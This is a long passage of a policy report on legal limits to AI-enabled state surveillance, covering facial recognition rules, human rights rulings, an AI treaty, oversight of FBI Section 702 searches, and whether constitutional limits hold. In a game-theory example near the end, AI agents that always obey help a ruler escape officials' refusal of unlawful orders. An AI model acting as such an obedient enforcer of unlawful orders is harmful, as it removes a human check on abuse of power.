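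The two rulings set a test of clarity, which a police force will usually pass if it writes down who may go on its watchlists and where it may scan, even if those rules are broad. The police write the rules themselves, so they can broaden them later without asking Parliament, although a new version could be challenged in court.

### Three million faces

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, according to its annual report. It counted ten of the alerts as false and made 962 arrests. That is one false alert for about every 310,000 faces scanned, or one for about every 208 alerts. The second rate is more useful to someone the system has just flagged. Both rates are low, and much lower than those of the system in the earlier example, which wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand and would have produced about 3,100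 false alerts here.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to show that the live system is biased, but other tests give reason to worry. The National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm that police used to search stored photographs for a face. At one setting, the algorithm returned a false match for 5.5% of Black subjects and 0.04% of white subjects who were not in the database. The Home Office says that a replacement, which it has tested and found free of bias, will be available from 2027.

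Accurate facial recognition also leaves open who should be on the watchlist. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or registration rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The software may have identified all 86 correctly, but police let 79 of them go.

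The Home Office also reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are strong evidence that the cameras find wanted people. But the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras, so the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras prevent offences.

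### The law Britain plans

The UK government consulted on new facial recognition rules from December 2025 to February 2026. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complained that the technology had spread across police forces and private companies "despite any specific legislation governing their use". On 4 November 2026 the Home Office largely conceded the point, calling the existing requirements a "vast patchwork", and promised a specific law. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), a Police Reform Bill would cover police and some safeguarding work in England and Wales. The bill had not become law by early December.

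The planned law would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that broke the rules. This would improve on guidance because the watchdog could have a deployment stopped without waiting for someone like Bridges or Thompson to sue. Police would also have to be "intelligence led", using the cameras only where officers believe wanted people could be present.

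That last condition may exclude very little, since some wanted person could always be present on a busy London street. The announcement does not mention prior approval of each use by a judge or other outsider, which the AI Act requires. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will support the adoption of new surveillance technologies, so Parliament may authorise more scanning than police do now. Whether the law protects anyone will depend largely on how it defines watchlists and what it says about protests.

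### What the human rights court requires

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. It asks whether an interference with someone's privacy has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and later arrested him, apparently after using facial recognition to identify him and live cameras in the metro to find him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.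 Russia never clearly admitted using facial recognition, but the judges inferred it from how quickly police had found him.

*Glukhin* covers the gap that Hungary's law exposed. The judges objected to both the identification from online pictures and the live search, though they thought the live search needed even stronger justification. A Hungarian marcher identified from a photograph days after the march could therefore have made a strong case in Strasbourg, whether or not the AI Act applied. But Glukhin waited almost four years for his judgment, and Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, has ignored it.

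The court is more permissive towards intelligence agencies. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned Britain's practice, revealed by Snowden, of tapping internet cables and searching the traffic in bulk. The judges held that a democracy may intercept communications in bulk if safeguards apply at every stage. Britain's earlier system did not meet this standard because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to search for terms tied to a particular person, such as an email address.

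The judgment also addresses a question debated in the United States, whether a machine can conduct a search. Kerr would generally say that no search occurs until a person sees the information. The Strasbourg court held that the right to privacy applies from the moment of interception and that the intrusion grows as the data moves through automated filtering towards an analyst. On that view, an AI model that reads a million messages interferes with privacy before any official opens the results, though the government may still be able to justify the interference.

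### An AI treaty with wide exits

The Council of Europe, which the Strasbourg court is part of, also drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that day, and Canada and Japan signed later. The treaty requires parties to keep AI used by public authorities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to offer remedies to people whose rights the AI violates. It bans no particular practice, but governments must consider whether they need bans of their own.

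The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence lets governments exempt much of what this report's imagined agency does. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided these respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. That condition adds little for countries already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and the treaty creates no court to enforce it against other countries.

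Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. A country could satisfy the second option with much weaker rules. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and that had not happened by the end of 2025. Signing does not bind a country to the treaty's main obligations, so the US signature has not changed US law.

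### South Korea regulates without bans

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes biometric analysis in criminal investigations and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for services. Providers of these systems must manage risks, arrange human supervision and tell people they are dealing with AI. People affected are entitled to a meaningful explanation of the result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

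South Korea's AI act, unlike the EU's, bans no use outright, and it exempts AI used only for defence or national security. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. In 2021 South Koreans learned that the justice ministry had given AI companies well over 100 million facial photographs of travellers, taken at border control, to develop an identification system. The new act would require more care and explanation around such a system but would not forbid it, so any prohibition would still have to come from privacy law.

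### Comparing the designs

The European systems differ most in who decides whether police may switch on the software. In the earlier example, police want to identify a woman because she attended a banned march, which is only a petty offence.

| Design | Who decides beforehand | Could police identify the marcher? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions (AI Act) | A judge or independent authority | Not live; the Act's main limits on recorded footage start in December 2027 | Police can argue about definitions such as "real-time" |
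| Case-by-case review (Strasbourg) | Nobody from the court | Probably not lawfully, live or later | Judgments take years |
| Police policy (Britain) | Senior officers | Only if the force's policy allows it and a court would find it proportionate | Police write the rules |

A ban is the easiest rule for a junior officer or a software supplier to apply because they don't have to weigh competing interests. But its drafters have to foresee the abuse, and the AI Act's ban covers only live facial recognition, while police can identify the same protester from a photograph a few days later. The European Court of Human Rights' approach handles unforeseen cases much better, but a person who might lose her job for attending a march needs to know before she goes whether police may identify her. British policy can change quickly as the technology improves, and it has allowed police to publish useful evidence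 on errors, but its flexibility also leaves the public relying on the restraint of the force that wants to use the cameras.

These approaches can work together, and in EU countries the first two already do. A legislature could adopt the AI Act's prior approval requirement and short list of serious crimes, apply them to recorded footage as well as live cameras, and rely on human rights review to cover whatever the drafters missed. Intelligence agencies would need separate rules, because both the AI Act and the new treaty leave room for these agencies to operate outside their limits. Courts have therefore had to supply most of the restraint. Besides the Strasbourg ruling on British interception, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that governments may not make telecoms companies hand over communications data to intelligence agencies indiscriminately.

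## Who enforces these laws, and have such laws worked?

People rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about, so the United States also relies on oversight by inspectors general, a privacy board, a secret court and congressional committees. Several of these overseers lost members or independence in 2025 and 2026. Still, the best-documented American example, the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data, suggests that well-designed rules can change what an agency does.

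### Why lawsuits rarely get far

Suppose the furniture importer suspects that the government has read her emails to the shipping agent in Dubai, and she sues. She must first establish standing by showing a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to target. Some had started flying abroad to talk in person. The Supreme Court rejected their case five to four. It held that they were only guessing that the government would intercept their calls, and that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance they feared.

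The government had assured the Court that someone else could challenge the law, because prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence derived from surveillance under it. But prosecutors had not been telling them, and gave the first notice eight months after the ruling. Notices are still rare. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that the government gave notice of its intent to use certain FISA evidence in six criminal proceedings in 2025 and two in 2024.

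If the importer did find proof, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Sometimes this ends the case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough technical evidence of internet tapping to establish standing, but in 2021 the Fourth Circuit dismissed its suit because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court held the following year, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, that FISA's procedure for judges to examine secret evidence in private had not displaced the privilege. With AI, suppliers' own secrecy is a further obstacle. Guariglia warned Congress that, combined with government secrecy, it prevents plaintiffs and independent auditors from examining training data and automated decisions.

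Plaintiffs who win in court can still lose on appeal because of immunity. In 2004 the government accidentally gave lawyers for an Islamic charity a classified document suggesting that it had wiretapped them. A judge eventually awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each, plus $2.5 million in legal fees. An appeals court reversed the awards in 2012 because Congress had never clearly allowed people to sue the government itself under the part of FISA the lawyers relied on. Individual officials have qualified immunity unless they broke "clearly established" law, and courts have established very little law about AI.

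A defendant can ask a judge to exclude illegally obtained evidence, but this helps only people whom the government prosecutes. A resident who is put on a watchlist because of their file has no trial at which to object. Even defendants often fail to get the evidence excluded. In *Hasbajrami*, the judge found the FBI's warrantless searches unconstitutional but still refused to exclude the evidence, because agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

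Congress cannot abolish the standing requirement, which comes from the Constitution. But it could let people sue the government directly, set a fixed sum in damages, and make agencies notify people once secrecy is no longer necessary.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

An inspector general works inside a department, reads its files, questions its staff and reports to Congress, but cannot order officials to stop a practice. Presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump removed about 17, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason. She declined to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

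The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has the narrower job of reviewing how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. It can see classified material and publish what it finds, but agencies can ignore its advice. The president dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025, leaving only the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Two of the three sued. In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled their removal unlawful, reasoning that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order within six weeks. It later put the appeal on hold pending a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to MLex's *PLCOB Democrats'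 suit on hold until US Supreme Court decides* (2025).

The Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It voted 6–3 to uphold the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause and overturn a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably covers commissions that wield executive power, for example by suing in federal court, issuing binding rules or deciding claims. The privacy board does none of these things, so its former members can argue that the ruling doesn't cover them. But they could lose even if it doesn't, because the law that created the board does not expressly require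 a reason for removal, and the D.C. Circuit had already framed the dispute as whether Congress restricted removals at all.

The decision's effect on the FTC is more certain. The agency relies on its commissioners to enforce its orders against location brokers, and a president can now dismiss them for doing so.

The privacy board published a review of signals intelligence safeguards in September 2025 and a report on Section 702 in 2026, so Americans for Responsible Innovation goes too far in saying that the board can no longer issue critical oversight reports. But the board now has only one member, so its reports can no longer include a dissent. In 2023, its three Democrats recommended that a court approve searches for Americans, and its two Republicans, including Williams, dissented.

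### The secret court, Congress and leaks

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has more power than either kind of watchdog, because it can refuse to approve a programme. For most of its history it heard only from the government. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside advisers, known as amici, to argue other positions. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's repeated improper searches for information about Americans were inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The amici proposed that agents write down a reason for each search before seeing the results, and the court endorsed the idea.

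The FBI's response shows how an agency can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. The FBI let agents pick a ready-made reason from a drop-down menu. In September 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts, and the FBI then required agents to type their own explanation. In 2020 and 2021, agents had improperly searched for information about people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court criticised the FBI throughout this period but kept renewing the programme.

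The court also learns about most violations from the government, as do other overseers. GAO (2026), Congress's audit agency, found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments (preliminary inquiries). The FBI acknowledged that this probably undercounts the breaches.

Congressional committees can demand documents, cut budgets and let a power expire, but they need truthful answers. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false, but the information was classified and he did not reveal it. He had a similar problem with the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on filtering tools. The public learned of the ruling from The New York Times, according to The American Prospect (2026), and the Cato Institute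 (2026) reported in June that the government was stonewalling Wyden's attempts to have it released.

Edward Snowden's leak showed that Clapper's answer was false three months after he gave it. Federal law protects intelligence employees who take a complaint to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but not those who give classified documents to a newspaper. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Employees have less reason to trust an inspector general's office if the president has just dismissed the inspector general.

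### What made the FBI's searches fall?

The FBI's figures give more detailed evidence on whether rules change behaviour. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) gives the totals up to 2024, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides the 2025 figures. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
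|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | From June, software leaves out Section 702 data unless the agent asks for it; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | From March, senior officials or lawyers approve searches for politicians, journalists and religious groups |
| 2023 | 57,094 | From June, penalties for careless searches; from September, lawyers approve every batch, and a tool for searching many databases at once loses access to FISA data |
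| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, lawyers approve every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

Changes in counting explain only a little of this. The FBI used to count every search, but now counts each search term once a year, however often agents use it. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports totals under the old method of up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. The table uses the new method for both years, so the switch did not cause the fall from 119,383 to 5,518.

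Another counting rule does exaggerate the swings. Agents can run many searches as a batch with one justification. If a batch of 50 includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. Most of the jump in 2021 came from batches in one investigation of foreign hackers. Agents ran 51 batches in the spring of 2022 but only one in the six months from September 2023. They have since gone back to using batches on a small scale. Batches accounted for 3,486 approved searches in 2025, so a few of them could explain that year's rise.

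The software change probably caused most of the first fall. Before it, agents checking a name in the FBI's systems searched foreign-intelligence data by default, often without realising it. In April 2022 the surveillance court called the new setting the "only apparent explanation" for the sudden drop. But the limit on large batches began in the same month as the software change, so it may also have contributed.

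The second fall is harder to explain. Much of it must have come before the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act took effect on 20 April 2024, almost five months into the counting year, although supporters of the current rules credit the act. At their average pace for 2023, agents would have run about 22,000 searches by that day, four times the actual total for the whole counting year. The penalties and system changes of 2023 may have caused the earlier decline, but the inspector general notes that nobody has analysed the causes.

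Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share without a proper basis also fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. In the year after the act, the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans and found 68 without a proper basis, or 0.7%. More than half of the 68 were typing errors.

These figures omit searches that agents made with the FBI's filter function, which let them pick an American from a list of a foreign target's contacts. Auditors have no records of these searches to check, and the FBI did not disable the tool until early 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), citing the privacy board's latest report, says that the FBI now treats such filtering as separate searches, which it records and restricts. But the Brennan Center, citing press accounts of the secret March ruling, says that the FBI was still using a similar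 tool outside the rules. The fall is too large to dismiss because of these omissions alone, but the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown.

The rules may also have stopped some useful searches. Several officials told the inspector general that they feared the FBI was missing threats. Employees spoke of "FISA jail" and "audit fatigue", though none of the agents and analysts interviewed said they had personally held back. Punishment was rare. Of more than 800 cases the FBI had judged by November 2024, it found negligence in six. A Just Security article favouring a warrant requirement argues that a judge's approval would relieve agents of this worry, and that a few thousand searches a year would no longer overwhelm the courts. The second point is a good reply to the government's old objection about workload, although it relies on the same incomplete totals.

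### Laws with weaker results

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin followed in 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had since asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which found a match. Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches, mostly run by a neighbouring town's police. A San Francisco police spokesman acknowledged that the requests broke the city's rules. Eighteen known searches is a small number for two large police forces over several years, so the bans probably reduced use. But the true number is unknown, because reporters could find only the searches that left a record.

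New Orleans had a more serious failure. Its city council allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, and required reports on each use. But from early 2023, a private network of cameras scanned faces in the street and sent alerts straight to officers' phones. This gave the police much the same benefit as if they had owned the cameras and run the software themselves. When The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in 2025, it linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests.

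More than 20 American cities and counties have broader ordinances that require elected officials' approval for surveillance technology. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, examines Seattle's ordinance and compares it with those of five other cities. They found that the laws produced detailed public descriptions of each technology, but that city employees sometimes failed to recognise that a system relied on algorithms or machine learning. The study did not test whether the ordinances reduced police surveillance. Researchers would have to compare similar cities with and without ordinances to find out, and police without an ordinance have little reason to keep the necessary records.

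The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 had mixed results. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but the agency could ask phone companies for the records of a suspect, the suspect's contacts, and those contacts' contacts. If each person has 100 contacts, one suspect leads to as many as 10,100 other people. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets for such requests and received more than 534 million records, including duplicates.

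In 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. Because the agency could not separate these from the lawful records, it deleted everything it had collected under the new system. It shut the programme down early the next year, and the legal authority expired in 2020. The privacy board found that the programme had cost $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The act stopped the practice it named but still allowed collection on a scale that few voters would have expected. The programme seems to have ended more because of its poor value than because of the act's limits.

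### What AI could add to oversight

Overseers work from the records that agencies keep, so a dishonest official might delete an entry to hide abuse. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable. The software computes a short code from each entry and adds it to the next one, so changing or deleting an old entry alters every code after it. If the agency sends the latest code to the surveillance court each night, it cannot later alter those entries without creating a mismatch with the court's copy.

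The technique works in other fields. Companies that issue security certificates for websites record them in public logs of this kind, and in 2015 the logs showed that Symantec had issued unauthorised certificates for Google's sites. Estonia uses a related method to protect the integrity of government records, and residents can check much of their data to see which officials have looked it up. The technique is still a proposal for secret surveillance. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues designed a system in which courts, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments about surveillance orders, so that the public could check the totals without learning whom the orders named.

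Automatic auditing is further along. Since 2024, an FBI dashboard has let lawyers and managers see searches in nearly real time. The FBI's audit office also built a training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains the rating. The office planned to launch the tool in August 2025, though some employees worried that it would discourage proper searches. Other agencies have made less progress. POGO, a watchdog group, reports that the NSA's inspector general found the agency had not finished its system for preventing improper searches for information about Americans.

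A language model could read the reason for every search, including searches that the FBI labels as foreign. Justice Department lawyers check only samples of those, and in one set of 10,667 they found 64 that were really searches for Americans. If a model read 5,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each search, checking all 7,413 searches from 2025 would cost about $110 at the price of GPT-6 Sol, and checking the nearly three million from 2021 would cost about $44,000. Secure servers and people to examine the flagged searches would add to the cost.

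An AI agent could soon run more searches in an afternoon than FBI staff ran in 2025, too many for human lawyers to approve one at a time. Requiring a lawyer's approval would then limit how much the FBI could search, much as requiring a hearing limits how many people's benefits an agency can stop. Officials would probably press to let another AI approve the searches. Congress should refuse unless an outside body controls that AI and a person remains responsible for each decision.

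Giving overseers models as good as the agencies' own is still an idea, and better models would not solve the problem of access. The Justice Department's reviewers cannot enter the FBI's search systems and work from logs the FBI sends every week. An excellent model reading those logs would have missed the filter function, because the FBI never logged it. The law should therefore require a record whenever software shows information about a person to an official or to an AI agent acting for one, whatever the agency calls the operation. Overseers should also be able to run their own tests on the live system.

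Oversight offices also need staff. The FBI's national security audit unit had three employees and three contractors during the inspector general's review, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. In spring 2025 the FBI abolished the assistant director post that had led the audit office and moved the office into another division.

### Which features go with compliance?

Of these safeguards, software defaults have the strongest support from the FBI's experience, where searches fell by about 96% in a single year after one setting was changed. Approval by a second person also seems to help. Batch searches produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021, but reviewers have found only two since lawyers began approving every batch. Requiring agents to write down their reasons probably helped too, by making them think and by giving auditors something to check.

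These measures worked under outside pressure. The FBI adopted many of them after the court or Justice Department leaders demanded change, and reviewers from another part of the department had found the violations. The cities had clear bans, but in these cases reporters discovered the breaches. Outside review therefore looks essential, although a reviewer the president can fire may be less willing to report bad news.

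Most of the evidence that a personal right to sue works comes from lawsuits against companies. Suits under Illinois's biometric law changed what Facebook and Clearview did, but standing, secrecy and immunity have kept most surveillance cases against the federal government from reaching a judgment. These cases therefore don't show how agencies would behave without those barriers.

This evidence is thin support for a general theory, because the best figures describe one agency, which introduced several rules at once and supplied most of the data itself. Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. It may already be possible to compare its error rate, and the threats it found or missed, with those of similar offices. That comparison would show more about whether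 such rules work than another national total.

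## Would limits hold against a determined government, and should they be permanent?

James Madison, who later drafted the US Bill of Rights, doubted that such documents restrained anyone. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788, he called them "parchment barriers" and complained that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated them. He had seen Virginia's bill of rights fail "in every instance where it has been opposed to a popular current".

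Sceptics point out that a statute can stop an official only if other people enforce it, and those people need a reason to try. As Daryl Levinson (2011) points out in *Parchment and Politics*, judges have no soldiers, so calling them the enforcers doesn't explain why powerful people obey them. A president determined to keep files on the opposition could dismiss inspectors, obtain a favourable legal opinion and ignore an injunction.

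AI makes this argument stronger. Roger Myerson (2008) modelled why rulers accept checks on their power. A leader needs supporters, but supporters know that leaders are tempted not to reward them after winning. A leader who lets supporters form a court that could bring him down can therefore recruit more of them than an absolute ruler can. A ruler with enough loyal AI agents would not need to make that bargain, so AI could remove his reason for accepting limits as well as his need for people who might refuse an order.

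Sceptics who doubt that limits would hold can point to American wiretapping law. FISA made unauthorised wiretapping a crime, but in October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders, and a Justice Department lawyer advised that Congress could not restrict the president's wartime surveillance. The programme ran for four years before The New York Times revealed it. Prosecutors charged nobody for running it. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped and passed Section 702, which legalised much of the surveillance.

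### How a clear law helps people act together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits when they expect people to resist abuses together, but each person will resist only if enough others do. People also disagree about what counts as abuse, and a ruler can divide them by mistreating one group and rewarding another. A well-known rule makes it easier for them to agree on when to resist. If the constitution forbids jailing anyone without trial and soldiers jail a newspaper editor, then judges, shopkeepers and opposition voters all know that the government has broken the rule, and each knows that the others know it.

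This works only if people can recognise a breach. Gillian Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that people can enforce rules together only if the rules are clear, open, stable and universal. Slotkin's ban on using AI to profile people without an individual reason comes fairly close to meeting that standard. The Senate committee's ban exempts whatever other laws permit, so even lawyers would disagree about whether anyone had broken it. People must also find out about a breach, so a ban on secret surveillance needs reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

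Other scholars doubt that the general public is the main enforcer of limits on government. In *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Gonzalez de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) observe that constitutional rules often have no effect and argue that the administrators who carry out policy are the people who restrain rulers. Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn (2013) model how this happens in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*. An official who carries out an illegal order risks being punished later. The expected penalty is *t* × *s* × *K*, where *t* is the chance that the ruler loses power, *s* is the chance that somebody then holds the official to account, and *K* is the size of the penalty. The ruler is less likely to fall if more officials obey, so each official's best choice depends on what the others do.

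Suppose a president orders 100 officers to arrest opposition candidates. Each officer who obeys gets a reward worth 30 points, but loses 100 points if the president falls. The president's chance of falling equals the share of officers who refuse. If 90 officers obey, that chance is about 10%, so another officer who obeys gains 30 points and expects to lose 10, and he obeys too. If 90 refuse, the chance is about 90%, so he would expect to lose 90 points, and he refuses. The same officers could settle on either outcome, depending on what they expect each other to do, and a well-known law against arresting candidates makes each officer expect the others to refuse.

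Now suppose machines that always obey replace 80 of the officers. Even if the remaining 20 all refuse, the president has only a 20% chance of falling. Each officer then expects to lose 20 points and gain 30 by obeying, so the officers obey. With these invented numbers, the law stops working once machines replace about 70% of the officers. A government could therefore escape this check long before it replaced them all. Machines that refused unlawful orders would have the opposite effect, because the officers could count on 80 refusals before deciding.

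Bush's programme also provides some evidence for the coordination argument. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders concluded that part of the programme had no legal basis. The acting attorney general, James Comey, the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, and several colleagues prepared to resign together, and Bush changed the programme. FISA had not prevented the surveillance, but it gave these officials common ground for refusing to approve it. Much of the wiretapping continued, however, and the public knew nothing about the dispute at the time.

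For now, rulers need people to enforce their orders. Jason Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's enforcers can shirk or defect however much its cameras record. Even China's government sometimes gives way. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts how crowds across the country protested against covid controls in November 2022 by holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of those controls since the pandemic began, though economic strain had also pushed it to ease them.

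### Emergencies as a way out

Most constitutions let the government suspend some rights in an emergency, so a government can often get around a limit without breaking it. Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India in June 1975, thirteen days after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. The authorities jailed more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. In April 1976 the Supreme Court held, by four votes to one, that prisoners could not ask a court to review their detention while the emergency lasted. The emergency ended only after Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost.

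France declared a state of emergency in November 2015, after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. The authorities could then search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, they had confined at least 24 climate activists to their homes during the Paris climate summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and when it ended after nearly two years, a new law made versions of several of the powers permanent.

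France's emergency powers had expiry dates, but legislators kept renewing them. In 2004 the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder. A simple majority could approve the first extension, but later ones would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so that a small minority could eventually end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. An emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of all members and lasts at most three months.

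A threshold can be much harder to meet if it counts all members rather than only those voting. In July 2017, France's National Assembly approved the last extension of the state of emergency by 137 votes to 13, which was 91% of those voting but only 24% of its 577 seats. A rising threshold would not have stopped the emergency in its first week, when the Assembly voted 551 to 6, but it works against emergencies that continue after most people have stopped paying attention.

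Some rights should survive a genuine emergency. In 1978 India's Parliament amended the constitution so that no emergency could suspend the right to life and personal liberty. The European Convention on Human Rights likewise never allows torture or slavery, but it does let governments suspend the right to privacy in an emergency. A surveillance statute could allow faster searches in a crisis while still banning profiling of people by politics or religion and preserving the right to go to court. It should also require agencies to delete whatever they collected under the emergency rules once the emergency ends.

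US law only weakly limits a president's emergency powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency alone and renew it every year. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto that vote, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency. Presidents were still renewing Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran more than 45 years later. Members of both parties have backed bills that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

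### What could a constitutional amendment add?

Amodei raised the possibility of an amendment without proposing any wording. One might read:

> No government in the United States shall use automated systems to profile people's beliefs, associations or movements without specific grounds to suspect each person of wrongdoing, however it obtained the information. Any person in the United States may sue to enforce this article.

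Two-thirds of both houses of Congress must propose an amendment to the U.S. Constitution, or two-thirds of the states can call a convention to do so. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. If every member votes, an amendment proposed by Congress needs 290 representatives and 67 senators. Ratification needs 38 states, so 13 can block it. The tied House vote in 2024 on a warrant rule for Section 702 searches was 78 votes short of 290. Still, constitutional privacy protections have been popular where voters have had a say. Missouri in 2014, Michigan in 2020 and Montana in 2022 amended their state constitutions to protect electronic data and communications from unreasonable searches, with nearly 89% of voters in favor in Michigan. These state amendments do not bind federal agencies.

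An amendment to the federal Constitution could do several things that a statute could not. No later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. A president could not argue, as Bush's lawyers did, that the Constitution allowed him to do what a statute prohibited, because the prohibition would be in the Constitution itself. The amendment could relax the standing requirement, so that people could sue without proving that the government had watched them. It could also create a watchdog whose members the president could not dismiss, which the Supreme Court's recent rulings make very difficult to do by statute.

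An oversight body might last longer than a ban. Levinson suggests that political institutions usually become entrenched more easily than rules about particular outcomes. People spend time learning how an institution works and build careers and alliances around it, so they have reasons to defend it. Fewer people have a personal stake in keeping a bare prohibition.

Judges would still decide what the words meant. Under the First Amendment, Congress shall make "no law" abridging free speech, yet courts uphold laws against fraud and threats. Curtis Bradley and Neil Siegel (2015) argue that how clear a constitutional text seems depends partly on its purpose, the consequences of a reading, and past practice. A court would probably hold in a quiet year that the sample amendment forbids the imagined city's million files, but after a bombing it might accept that living near the suspect counts as "specific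 grounds".

Permanent limits also have drawbacks. Madison advised against absolute restrictions that a government might override in an emergency, because after repeated violations "they will lose even their ordinary efficacy". Amodei reports that when Anthropic fixed a list of requirements for its own safety rules in advance, minor ones could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. He adds that a company can revise its rules much more easily than a legislature can. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026) wants AI laws to include expiry dates and data-gathering requirements so that legislators can see whether the laws work.

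Frazier is mainly concerned with rules on companies, where an outdated requirement wastes money and slows useful products. Limits on the state should not lapse just because a government waits, but their details could be easy to update. An amendment would establish the principle, the right to sue and the watchdog, while a statute would define terms such as "automated systems".

### Could survival require mass surveillance?

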